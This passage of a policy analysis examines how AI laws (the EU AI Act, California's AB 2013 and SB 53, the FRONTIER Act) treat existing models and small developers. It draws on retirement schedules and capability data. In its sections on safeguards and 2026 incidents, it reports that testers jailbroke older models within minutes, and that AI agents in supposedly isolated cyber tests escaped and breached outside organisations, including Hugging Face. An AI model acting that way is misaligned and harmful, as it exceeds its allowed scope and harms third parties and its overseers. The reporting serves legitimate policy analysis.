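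The bans come closest to applying immediately. The two new ones cover systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. But they apply only to placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. From 2 December 2026, a business that uses a 2023 image generator to make such material breaks the law. The company that published the generator in 2023 and hasn't changed it since could argue that it has placed nothing on the market since the ban began. The European Union's recitals call for providers to respond when people get around their safeguards, but only with measures that are reasonable given how they released the system, for example as open source.

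### New copies of an old design

Companies sell the same design for years, so lawmakers have to decide whether a cut-off applies to the design or to each unit. Under recital 39 of the Omnibus, the cut-off for high-risk systems applies to the design. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit before the cut-off, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without new duties or certification, as long as the design stays the same. For example, a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a hiring tool on 1 December 2027 could sell the unchanged tool to a thousand private employers in 2029 under the same exemption.

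The Omnibus also let more products qualify for the exemption by moving the cut-off for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. This gave providers another sixteen months to launch a hiring tool and keep it exempt for as long as they leave its design alone. For Annex I products, the extension was two years. The recitals attribute the later start to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Those delays are a good reason to let providers comply later, but they don't explain why a tool launched in those months should stay exempt once the standards exist.

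The wording of recital 39 suits physical products better than software. A hiring service may change every week, and nobody can say with confidence how many small updates it can receive before it stops being the same "type and model". The recital is also unclear about small changes, because one sentence makes the exemption depend on an unchanged design and another ends it only after a significant change. Article 111, the binding text, mentions only significant changes, so minor updates probably don't end the exemption.

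A harder case is a hiring tool that sends each application to another company's general-purpose model. If that company replaces the model with a better one, the tool may rank applicants quite differently even though its seller has changed nothing. Neither Article 111 nor the recital covers this situation.

### Three products on one timeline

Suppose a company released a chatbot model in 2024, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, and still sells access to it. In March 2027, another company launches a tool for ranking job applications and sells it to private employers. In 2028, a public agency buys the same tool.

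| Date | Chatbot model from 2024 | Hiring tool, private employer | Same tool, public agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans apply to the chatbot | Not yet on sale | Not yet on sale |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newer models only | Not yet on sale | Not yet on sale |
| 2 August 2026 | Chatbot must tell users it is a machine | Not yet on sale | Not yet on sale |
| 2 December 2026 | Chatbot must mark its output; new bans apply | Not yet on sale | Not yet on sale |
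| 2 August 2027 | Model must meet the general-purpose duties | On sale; no high-risk duties yet | Not yet bought |
| 2 December 2027 | No change | Exempt until a significant design change | Exempt for now |
| 2 August 2030 | No change | Still exempt if the design is the same | Provider and agency must comply |

By August 2027, the chatbot's provider needs technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Because the model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the provider must also test it, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. An improved version from late 2026, built on the same pre-training run, would count as the same model and presumably have the same deadline.

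The original act would not have exempted the hiring tool, because the tool launched in March 2027, after the original cut-off. The amended act's exemption benefits employers as well as the seller, since it covers "operators", which includes businesses that use the system. If the seller replaces the ranking model in 2029, that would probably be a significant design change. The tool would then need a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the act's requirements, and the seller would have to meet the other high-risk duties.

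For the public agency, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the tool hasn't changed. The Omnibus moved the cut-off but kept this deadline, shortening the time between them from four years to two years and eight months. The deadline covers systems "intended to be used by public authorities", which clearly includes a tool that its seller advertises to government departments. A seller that designed the tool for private firms could argue that one agency's purchase doesn't change the tool's intended use. If that argument succeeded, neither the seller nor the agency would have to comply in 2030. If it failed, a job applicant whom the tool ranked poorly in 2031 would have more legal protection at the agency than at a private employer using identical software.

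### Training data that nobody documented

A developer that trained a model in 2023 may no longer know exactly what went into it. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ* on training-data summaries, the public summary must include the names of the programs that collected web pages, the collection period, the large public datasets used and any user data. The provider must also list the top 10% of the domains it collected from. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large company that collected text from 2 million domains would have to name 200,000, while a small one would name 1,000.

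The Commission published the template for these summaries on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began for new models (*Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, 2025). Many older models had finished training long before then. Their developers had known since 2024 that the act would require a summary, but not which records they would need.

The FAQ lets the provider of a model from before August 2025 leave out information that it cannot find despite its best efforts, or that would be a disproportionate burden to find. The provider must state and justify the gap in the published summary. The same applies to open-source models, whose providers also have to publish summaries.

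This seems a sensible compromise because it excuses only the missing item and leaves the rest of the duty in place. But claims of missing information are hard to check. A company that doesn't want to reveal a source has a reason to call its records incomplete, and an author or publisher reading the summary can't tell whether the company lost the information or is withholding it. The Commission can demand information from the provider, and the allowance will work only if officials use that power to question some of these explanations.

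### California's look-back date

California's training-data law, AB 2013, covers older systems. According to the statutory text in AGORA, developers had to post documentation about their training data by 1 January 2026 for generative AI systems and services released on or after 1 January 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, after that cutoff, so the law covers almost every chatbot now available to the public. The 2024 chatbot in the timeline needed its California documentation nineteen months before its EU summary is due.

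The duty applies again before each later release or substantial modification. AB 2013, unlike SB 53, defines a substantial modification. It is a new version or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance", including through retraining or fine-tuning, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. "Its" refers to the system or service, so a new tool or a longer reasoning budget would count if it made a material difference. SB 53 leaves unclear whether these and some other changes count.

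AB 2013 has no revenue limit or compute threshold, so it covers small labs and efficient labs if they offer a generative system to Californians. It also covers older open-weight models offered there, because the duty applies whether or not users pay. It doesn't cover internal models, which the public can't use, or data centres. The exemptions FindLaw lists are narrow, covering certain security uses, the operation of aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body.

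A look-back date is easier to accept when the duty takes little work. AB 2013 requires a high-level summary of training data, which a developer can probably write from incomplete records, but no safety tests. California's legislators did not put a similar date in SB 53, which requires large developers to include risk assessments in their transparency reports.

Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged AB 2013 in federal court, arguing that the law is too vague, would "eviscerate" trade secrets, and makes the company share valuable data without compensation, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). The claims rest on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains. In March 2026, the court refused to suspend the law while the case continues because it found that xAI had relied on generalizations and hypotheticals,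 according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

California's position is less secure than that ruling suggests. Lawfare reported that the judge also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free-speech claim. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight Institute, which supports the law, filed a brief in July 2026, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). But the objections in these reports apply to new systems as much as old ones. If xAI won on those grounds, the ruling would threaten disclosure laws generally and do little to settle whether look-back dates are lawful.

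### Arguments for exempting existing AI

The main fairness argument for grandfather clauses is that developers and customers relied on the old rules. A developer that released a model in 2023 followed the law of the time and signed contracts on that basis, and its customers then built their own products on the model. Changing the rules afterwards can seem unfair to all of them. The objection is strongest against a law that punishes a finished act, for example by fining a company for a release that was legal when it happened. Article 111 instead sets conditions for conduct after a future date, and the developer of a closed model can meet them or stop selling access.

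Reliance is also a weak argument for exempting products launched after companies knew the rules were coming. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so a company that launches a hiring tool in March 2027 will have had more than two and a half years' notice that the EU intended to regulate such tools. Customers have a better case, because an employer or software company may need months to replace a product that disappears. A catch-up deadline gives them that time without exempting the product permanently.

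Cost is a more serious objection for small sellers. An older product has fewer years of sales left to pay for compliance, and a conformity assessment might cost more than an ageing hiring tool has left to earn. The seller would probably withdraw the tool, which would be a loss for the seller and its customers, but job applicants face the same risks whether the tool dates from 2027 or 2028. For a large developer of general-purpose models, the cost is probably much lower, because it can run the tests it built for newer models on an older one. Where one requirement costs far too much, lawmakers can waive that requirement alone, as the Commission does for training data.

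Compliance is sometimes impossible. A developer can't recreate records it deleted, and it may not be able to remove one source of data from a finished model without retraining it. But these problems with how the model was made don't prevent the developer from testing what it can do today, reporting accidents or guarding weights it still holds. Exempting the whole model because some records are missing would give up tests that the developer could run now.

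The argument for exempting older open-weight models is the hardest to answer, because developers no longer control the copies and could not retrieve them even if the Commission requested a recall. If a rule requires a recall or a new safeguard on every copy, exempting these models only acknowledges that their developers cannot comply.

Many duties don't require control over the copies, however. In the EU, for example, the provider of an older open-source model without systemic risk mainly has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. This lighter treatment applies only if the model's licence is actually open. The European Commission excludes licences with restrictions such as a ban on commercial use or a requirement that very large users obtain extra permission. If the model poses systemic risk, the full set of duties applies. Protecting published weights from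 theft would be pointless, but the provider could still test the model and warn the companies that host it.

Those companies can filter requests, watch for misuse and shut down their own service, which the original developer cannot do. The marking duty already applies to providers of AI systems, so a company that builds a chatbot on a 2023 open-weight model has to mark the chatbot's output even if the model's developer does nothing. Legislators could require other safeguards from hosts in the same way, although this would not cover people who run the model privately on their own machines.

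## How much risk lies in models that a release trigger misses

The usual argument for exempting existing models is that developers replace them within a year or two, the models get no more capable in the meantime, and anyone planning harm would pick a newer one. If so, a rule that covers only new releases would soon cover almost all of the risk. Retirement schedules, test results and the accidents of 2026 give some evidence on each part of the argument.

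### How long closed models stay on sale

The table's shutdown dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a newer OpenAI schedule. Most release dates come from a database run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The dates are for the API, the interface through which businesses connect their own software to a model.

| Model | Released | API shutdown | Time on sale |
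|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 36 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 14 January 2027 (last versions, planned) | 32 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (planned) | 16 months |
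| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 22 January 2027 (planned) | 14 months |

The models released in 2023 and 2024 stayed on sale for 22 to 36 months, and those released in 2025 for 12 to 16, so models are being replaced much faster. But the sample is small and covers large models from two companies, and cheap models can last longer. Anthropic sold Claude Haiku 3, a small model from March 2024, for 25 months.

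Cost explains much of the turnover. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the cost of keeping old models available rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. No law requires these retirements, and a company with spare hardware could reverse them. Anthropic hopes to make its past models public again someday.

An exemption for old releases tends to matter less over time for closed models, because their developers withdraw them. On current schedules, OpenAI and Anthropic will have withdrawn nearly all their general-purpose models released before August 2025 by August 2027, when the EU's extra time for such models to comply ends.

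The bigger problem comes when a rule starts, because the existing models it exempts include the newest ones on the market. A rule that covered only releases from 1 January 2027 onward would exempt GPT-6.2 Astra, which the product-lifetime tracker endoflife.date lists as released on 17 November 2026. It would also exempt Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic does not plan to retire before 9 November 2027. For most of a year, the rule could miss some of the most capable models on sale.

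A model can also remain available after its developer retires it. Amazon's Bedrock service and one of Google's cloud services set their own retirement dates for Claude models. OpenAI sometimes lets a customer pay for dedicated hardware and keep using a model after its shutdown date. Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers, and to API customers on request. If a developer's duties ended when it retired a model, the law would need to define "retired."

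The schedules also suggest how much time customers need. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model, and Anthropic gives at least 60 days. A law that gave developers a year to bring existing models into compliance would give customers more warning than either company now promises.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

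OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. Business and education customers could still use it inside custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. For API customers, OpenAI scheduled the original May 2024 version to shut down in October 2026 and the last two versions in January 2027, about seventeen months after it first removed the model from ChatGPT.

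By January 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose GPT-4o on a given day, which supports the argument that newer models replace older ones. But 0.1% is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and the figure doesn't count people who used GPT-4o through other companies' products.

The remaining GPT-4o users would not necessarily have switched to a more capable model. GPT-4o was known for trying to please people, and The Decoder reports that some had become attached to it. If a model harms people by encouraging them to depend on it, the harm varies with how many people use it and how, and a more capable alternative may not draw them away. The argument that newer models make older ones irrelevant is much stronger for deliberate misuse, where people presumably want the most capable tool they can get.

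Parts of a retired model may also remain in use under another name. ChatGPT's voice and image features use a base model similar to GPT-4o's, although OpenAI considers them different models. The EU counts versions built on the same pre-training run as one model, so its classification of these models would depend on whether they share a run.

### How much a model can improve after release

Changes such as added tools, longer reasoning and fine-tuning can make a released model much more capable. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews five kinds of improvement: tools, better prompts, scaffolding (software that organises a model's work into steps), methods of choosing the best of several answers, and further training on newly generated data.

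Because the improvements helped with different tasks, the researchers needed a common unit. They estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same gain, and called this the compute-equivalent gain. If it equals k for a model trained with C operations, then

score of the improved model at C = score of an unimproved model at k × C

Most of the improvements had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, a gain of 5 makes it perform the task like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26, which is above the threshold in the American state laws. The improved model's own training compute barely changes, because fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training.

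These figures come from models that are long out of date, and Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. Developers now build tool use and lengthy reasoning into many models before release, which may leave less to gain afterwards. Two fivefold gains also don't multiply into a 25-fold gain if they help with different tasks.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released V3 in December 2024 and later trained R1, a reasoning model, on top of it. Epoch AI gives V3 about 133 and the May 2025 version of R1 about 142 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. That nine-point rise is slightly larger than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Estimated training compute rose by about 21%, from 3.3 × 10^24 to 4.0 × 10^24. If another company had made the change, the added compute would have fallen well short of the one-third line in the EU's guidelines.

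The study *Beyond Success Rate* (July 2026) isolates the effect of spending more when a model is used. It calculates how each completed run would have scored if it had stopped at a lower budget, which keeps the model and the task the same. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, success rose as the models spent more money and generated more text, though by very different amounts. On BOTS v1, a defensive exercise that involves searching security records, runs that spent more did not necessarily score higher. Extra searches often came after the model had missed the crucial clue.

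Two tests are too few to conclude that a larger budget generally helps attackers more than defenders. They do show that a single figure for "gains after release" would be misleading, because the same increase in spending can matter a lot for one task and hardly at all for another. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, using illustrative rather than measured figures, that an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in one design may need only 10^24 in another that samples many answers or reasons for longer.

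Government testers have seen both smaller and larger changes in performance. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the Chinese model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt its developer recommended. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and then received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in training, under the same name. AISI reported that the newer version was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

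Users can apply most of these methods to newer models too, so an old model may improve without catching up. But because its abilities can change after release, a release-day test for dangerous abilities goes out of date as tools improve. A regulator who wants to know what the model can do now needs it tested again with current tools.

### Safeguards across generations

Older models can still be harmful even though they are less capable. In 2024, AISI first tested a model that outscored biologists with PhDs on the institute's private biology questions. Answering questions is easier than doing laboratory work, and later models are much further ahead, but models of that generation could already provide a good deal of biological knowledge.

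Older models can also be easier to misuse. According to the UK government, AISI's testers took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers still found some way around every system, and protection varied between companies, so this figure isn't a general rate of progress.

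Suppose a new model could complete 80% of a set of harmful tasks but blocks almost every request for them. An older model could complete only 50%, but its safeguards fail within minutes. The older model is more useful to someone who wants help with those tasks. If the older model is closed, its developer could fix much of this without retraining by putting its current filters in front of that model. A rule that applied only at release would not require the developer to do this.

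The older closed model adds little further risk once an open-weight model, which people can run without outside filters, can also do 50% of the tasks. The time this takes depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

### How far open-weight models lag

The main 2026 estimates are Epoch AI's measurement of general ability, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds an October estimate for cyber ability.

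| Evaluation | What it compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May | General ability | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, mid-2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | A long simulated network attack | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| CAISI, July | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
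| Epoch AI, October | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by finding the latest date on which the leading model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. It recalculated the index many times from resampled test results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the earlier leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. This standard is generous, and requiring the open-weight model to have a higher central score than the earlier leader lengthens the average lag to six months. The gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

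Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. CAISI's results fit the first reason. GLM-5.2 scored about 6 points below GPT-5.5 on a public software test, but 36 points below it on a private one. The private test may be harder, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

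AISI gave each model five attempts at each short task. Its longer test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and it estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the results probably understate their abilities slightly.

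AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests in 2025, so its newer figures show open-weight models catching up. Epoch's average lag instead rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026, but the two organisations measured different abilities. AISI also warns that open-weight models may not repeat the large jump in cyber ability that it saw from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Epoch's longer cyber estimate from October could reflect that jump, although the tests differ too much to be sure.

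On these figures, open-weight models match a leading closed model four to seven months after its release, while the closed model usually stays on sale for a year or more. Epoch scores GPT-5 at 150.0 and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, at 151.6, which is no real difference given the uncertainty. Kimi K2.6 came out almost eight months before GPT-5's planned shutdown, and withdrawing GPT-5 during those months would have done little to stop a determined person from getting similar general abilities. The same may not hold in biology, since AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

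By the same reasoning, very old open-weight models are also a small concern, because newer ones can do more and are just as free of outside control. The old ones also offer little advantage to people with limited hardware. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's collection found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

A recent open-weight model is different, because if its developer publishes it the day before a rule starts, it could remain the best unrestricted model for months while being exempt from the rule. Such a model can still be dangerous when it is half a year behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. The open-weight models were also cheaper in AISI's comparison. At list prices, a full run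 of its network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

There is little reason to rely on safeguards here. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten tasks that involved developing software attacks. People who run the model themselves can also remove its refusals. A duty to test an open-weight model is most useful before release, because the developer cannot recall the weights once they are published. This is a good argument for a release trigger.

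### The models in the 2026 incidents

The accidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 involved testing, and the models named in the reports were recent. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers the first three of the four Anthropic cases mentioned earlier and names Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Opus 4.7 went on sale on 16 April and Mythos 5 in June, so both were current when Anthropic disclosed the cases in July. The earliest tests took place in April, and some tests may have preceded the models' launches.

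OpenAI's most serious case was the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR, which tests AI models, investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents, copies of a model that act on their own with software tools, in a cyber evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. No customer was using these agents, and a duty tied to release would not have governed the test, whether or not the model behind them had been released.

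The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls that overstated because a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as attackers can. The incident partly supports Delangue because an open-weight model helped the defenders, but it is one case, and Hugging Face has far more technical skill than most hospitals.

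These incidents are not a fair sample of the harm that AI models cause. Companies mostly test new models, so those models have more chances to escape from a test. Companies can also examine their own records and publish what happened. But if someone uses a 2024 open-weight model to write malware on a private computer, there may be no record that connects the model to the attack. The absence of old models from the list is therefore weak evidence that they are safe. The list is better evidence that internal testing is dangerous, because those accidents did happen.

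### Whether age or internal use is the larger gap

Internal use looks like the larger gap for accidents. A company can use a model internally for months before launch, and may give it more freedom and fewer filters than the version customers get. The model may also be more capable than anything on sale, since leading companies hold some models back. None of the reasons for worrying less about old models applies, because no newer product has replaced it, outsiders have had no chance to test it, and its developer is still improving it. A release report could describe the dangers afterwards, but the Hugging Face attack had victims without any release.

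The risk that outsiders will misuse a model depends less on its age than on whether its developer still controls it. An older closed model probably adds the most risk in its first six months or so, before open-weight models match it, or for longer if its safeguards are much worse than those on newer models. The developer can update the filters or withdraw the model within months. Neither remedy works for a recent open-weight model, which the exemption for existing models would cover permanently.

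Lawmakers who want to reduce accidents should therefore start with duties during training, testing and internal use. Ending the exemption for older closed models would help less, but it would take developers little extra work because they already have newer filters and tests. It would reach fewer models than it might appear to if the compute threshold stayed at 10^26 operations. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 operations, a speculative estimate, and DeepSeek V4-Pro at 9.7 × 10^24. By those estimates, neither would count as a frontier model under the state laws even if it were newly released.

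## Which small developers fall below the thresholds

Whether a rule exempts a "small" developer depends on what the rule measures. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 falls below the 10^26 operations at which the state laws begin to apply, although OpenAI's revenue is far above any limit in those laws. A start-up funded by investors could have a model above the compute threshold and almost no revenue.

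### Four ways to be small

Revenue is the easiest measure to check because companies already keep accounts, but it is a poor guide to danger because a lab can work for years before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without offering a product, so nobody could tell from its sales whether it was training a very large model.

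Spending is closer to what matters, because large models are expensive to train. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many companies have used for large training runs, can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Suppose it averages 40% of that and rents for $2 an hour. Then a run of 10^26 operations takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours ≈ $139 million

Newer chips would lower the figure, while salaries and failed experiments would add to the cost of the whole project. The lab is small only in revenue, which is $50 million a year. On these assumptions, it has spent almost three times that on a single run.

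A lab can also be small in training compute, like the efficient lab with its 3.6 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates that several of DeepSeek's models fall in the same range.

The last measure is the number of users. Utah's HB 286 would have required the largest developers to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot that had 1 million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), from the telecoms news site Broadband Breakfast, reports that the bill died in the state Senate that year after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". A user count suits harms that grow with use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. It is much less useful for theft of the weights or an escape during testing, which can happen with a model that has no customers.

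### The two tiers of the state laws

California, New York and Illinois sort developers first by a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, then by a revenue threshold of $500 million in the previous calendar year. The table lists the requirements for each tier.

| Duty | Frontier developer below $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report at release | Yes | Yes |
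| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments in that report | No | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Published frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Regular summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Registration, in New York and Illinois | No | Yes |

The small lab therefore has to report a catastrophe to the state soon after it happens, but these laws don't require the lab to assess beforehand whether its model could cause one. The efficient lab has none of the duties in the table, however capable its model is.

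The revenue test includes affiliates' revenue, so a lab without sales is still a large developer if it belongs to a group with enough revenue. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a lab that earns $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 stays in the lower tier until January 2028, even though it may have had one of the world's most popular models for most of a year.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* had mentioned the same figure as one example of a cut-off the company had discussed internally, and had invited start-ups to comment. Raising the threshold to $500 million moved growing companies out of the upper tier. Legislators probably made the change to reduce opposition to the bill. Start-ups and investors had fought SB 1047 the year before, and most of the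 developers above the new threshold had already promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature concedes that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, instead applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. With a single training run costing $139 million, the small lab would have had the full set of duties. New York later switched to California's revenue test, which moved such a lab to the lower tier even though its capabilities had not changed.

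### The EU's two compute thresholds

The EU has no revenue threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video. Its provider has basic duties, such as preparing technical documentation and a training-data summary. Above 10^25 operations, the duties for systemic risk normally apply as well.

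Both figures allow exceptions. A provider can argue that a model above 10^25 doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that line based on its capabilities or number of users. One criterion for designation is a high impact on the EU market, which the act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The EU can therefore bring the efficient lab into the upper tier, but the state laws give officials no such power.

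The lower threshold reaches young companies. The French start-up Mistral was little more than a year old when it released Mistral Large 2 in July 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the model took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, which would have been about twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one.

Smaller firms have less paperwork in the EU, such as a shorter list of web domains in the training-data summary, but the main duties still apply to them. The maximum fine is also a larger share of their revenue, because it is never below €15 million. For a lab with €45 million in annual revenue, that is a third, compared with 3% for a large company. The Commission must keep actual fines proportionate, which should prevent the worst cases.

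### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. The proposal closest to the state laws is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. In June the two had circulated a broader draft that put its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill instead uses revenue and spending together, both measured with affiliates over the previous 36 months. The duties in the table come from the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

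| Tier | Who is in it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency report for new or substantially modified models; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Published framework, yearly independent audit, registration, reports on catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
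| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The federal bill's middle tier starts at about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in AI spending a year, averaged over three years, so it covers different companies than California's test does. Suppose company A has $600 million in revenue and spends $300 million on AI each year. It is a large developer in California, but its $900 million of AI spending over three years keeps it out of the federal middle tier. Company B has $50 million in revenue and spends $500 million on AI each year. It falls in California's lower tier but would be in the federal middle tier, because over three years it has $150 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in AI spending. Company B is more likely to build a dangerous model, so the federal test seems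 better targeted.

The bill still has a gap for developers with little or no revenue, because a developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A lab that had spent $5 billion of investors' money without selling anything would remain in the lowest tier, where it would need neither a framework nor an audit. Replacing "both" with "either" would close that gap, but it would also cover a company that earned $51 million and spent very little, unless the drafters also raised the revenue threshold.

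The bill's definition of an affiliate is also unusual. Legal definitions typically cover companies that control one another directly or through intermediaries, but the July text covers only control through an intermediary. Read literally, it would leave out a parent company that owns a lab directly, along with all the parent's revenue and spending. A court might well read the clause more broadly, but the drafters could fix it with a few words.

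Even the lowest tier would impose significant obligations and penalties. The release report would cover the model's risk assessments, which the state laws require only from large developers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's model, including internal use, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Failing to report could cost up to $1 million per violation per day, so a single 50-day violation could cost the small lab a year's revenue.

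None of this would affect the efficient lab, and the bill would make that hard to correct. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them, so lowering them would take a new act of Congress. The official must consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" in these reviews. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise a compute threshold, since it lets more ordinary companies cross it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they let developers build the same abilities with less compute.

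The bill's sponsors are now divided. Targeted News Service recorded that Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. The reports mention no change to the size thresholds.

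For small developers, the most important revision concerns state law. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Company A would then have lost its California duties as a large developer and taken on only those of the lowest federal tier. Under the November version, state laws that protect the public more than the federal act does would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Company A would still need a framework in California, and company B would need one under federal law.

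### Other federal bills and Anthropic's proposal

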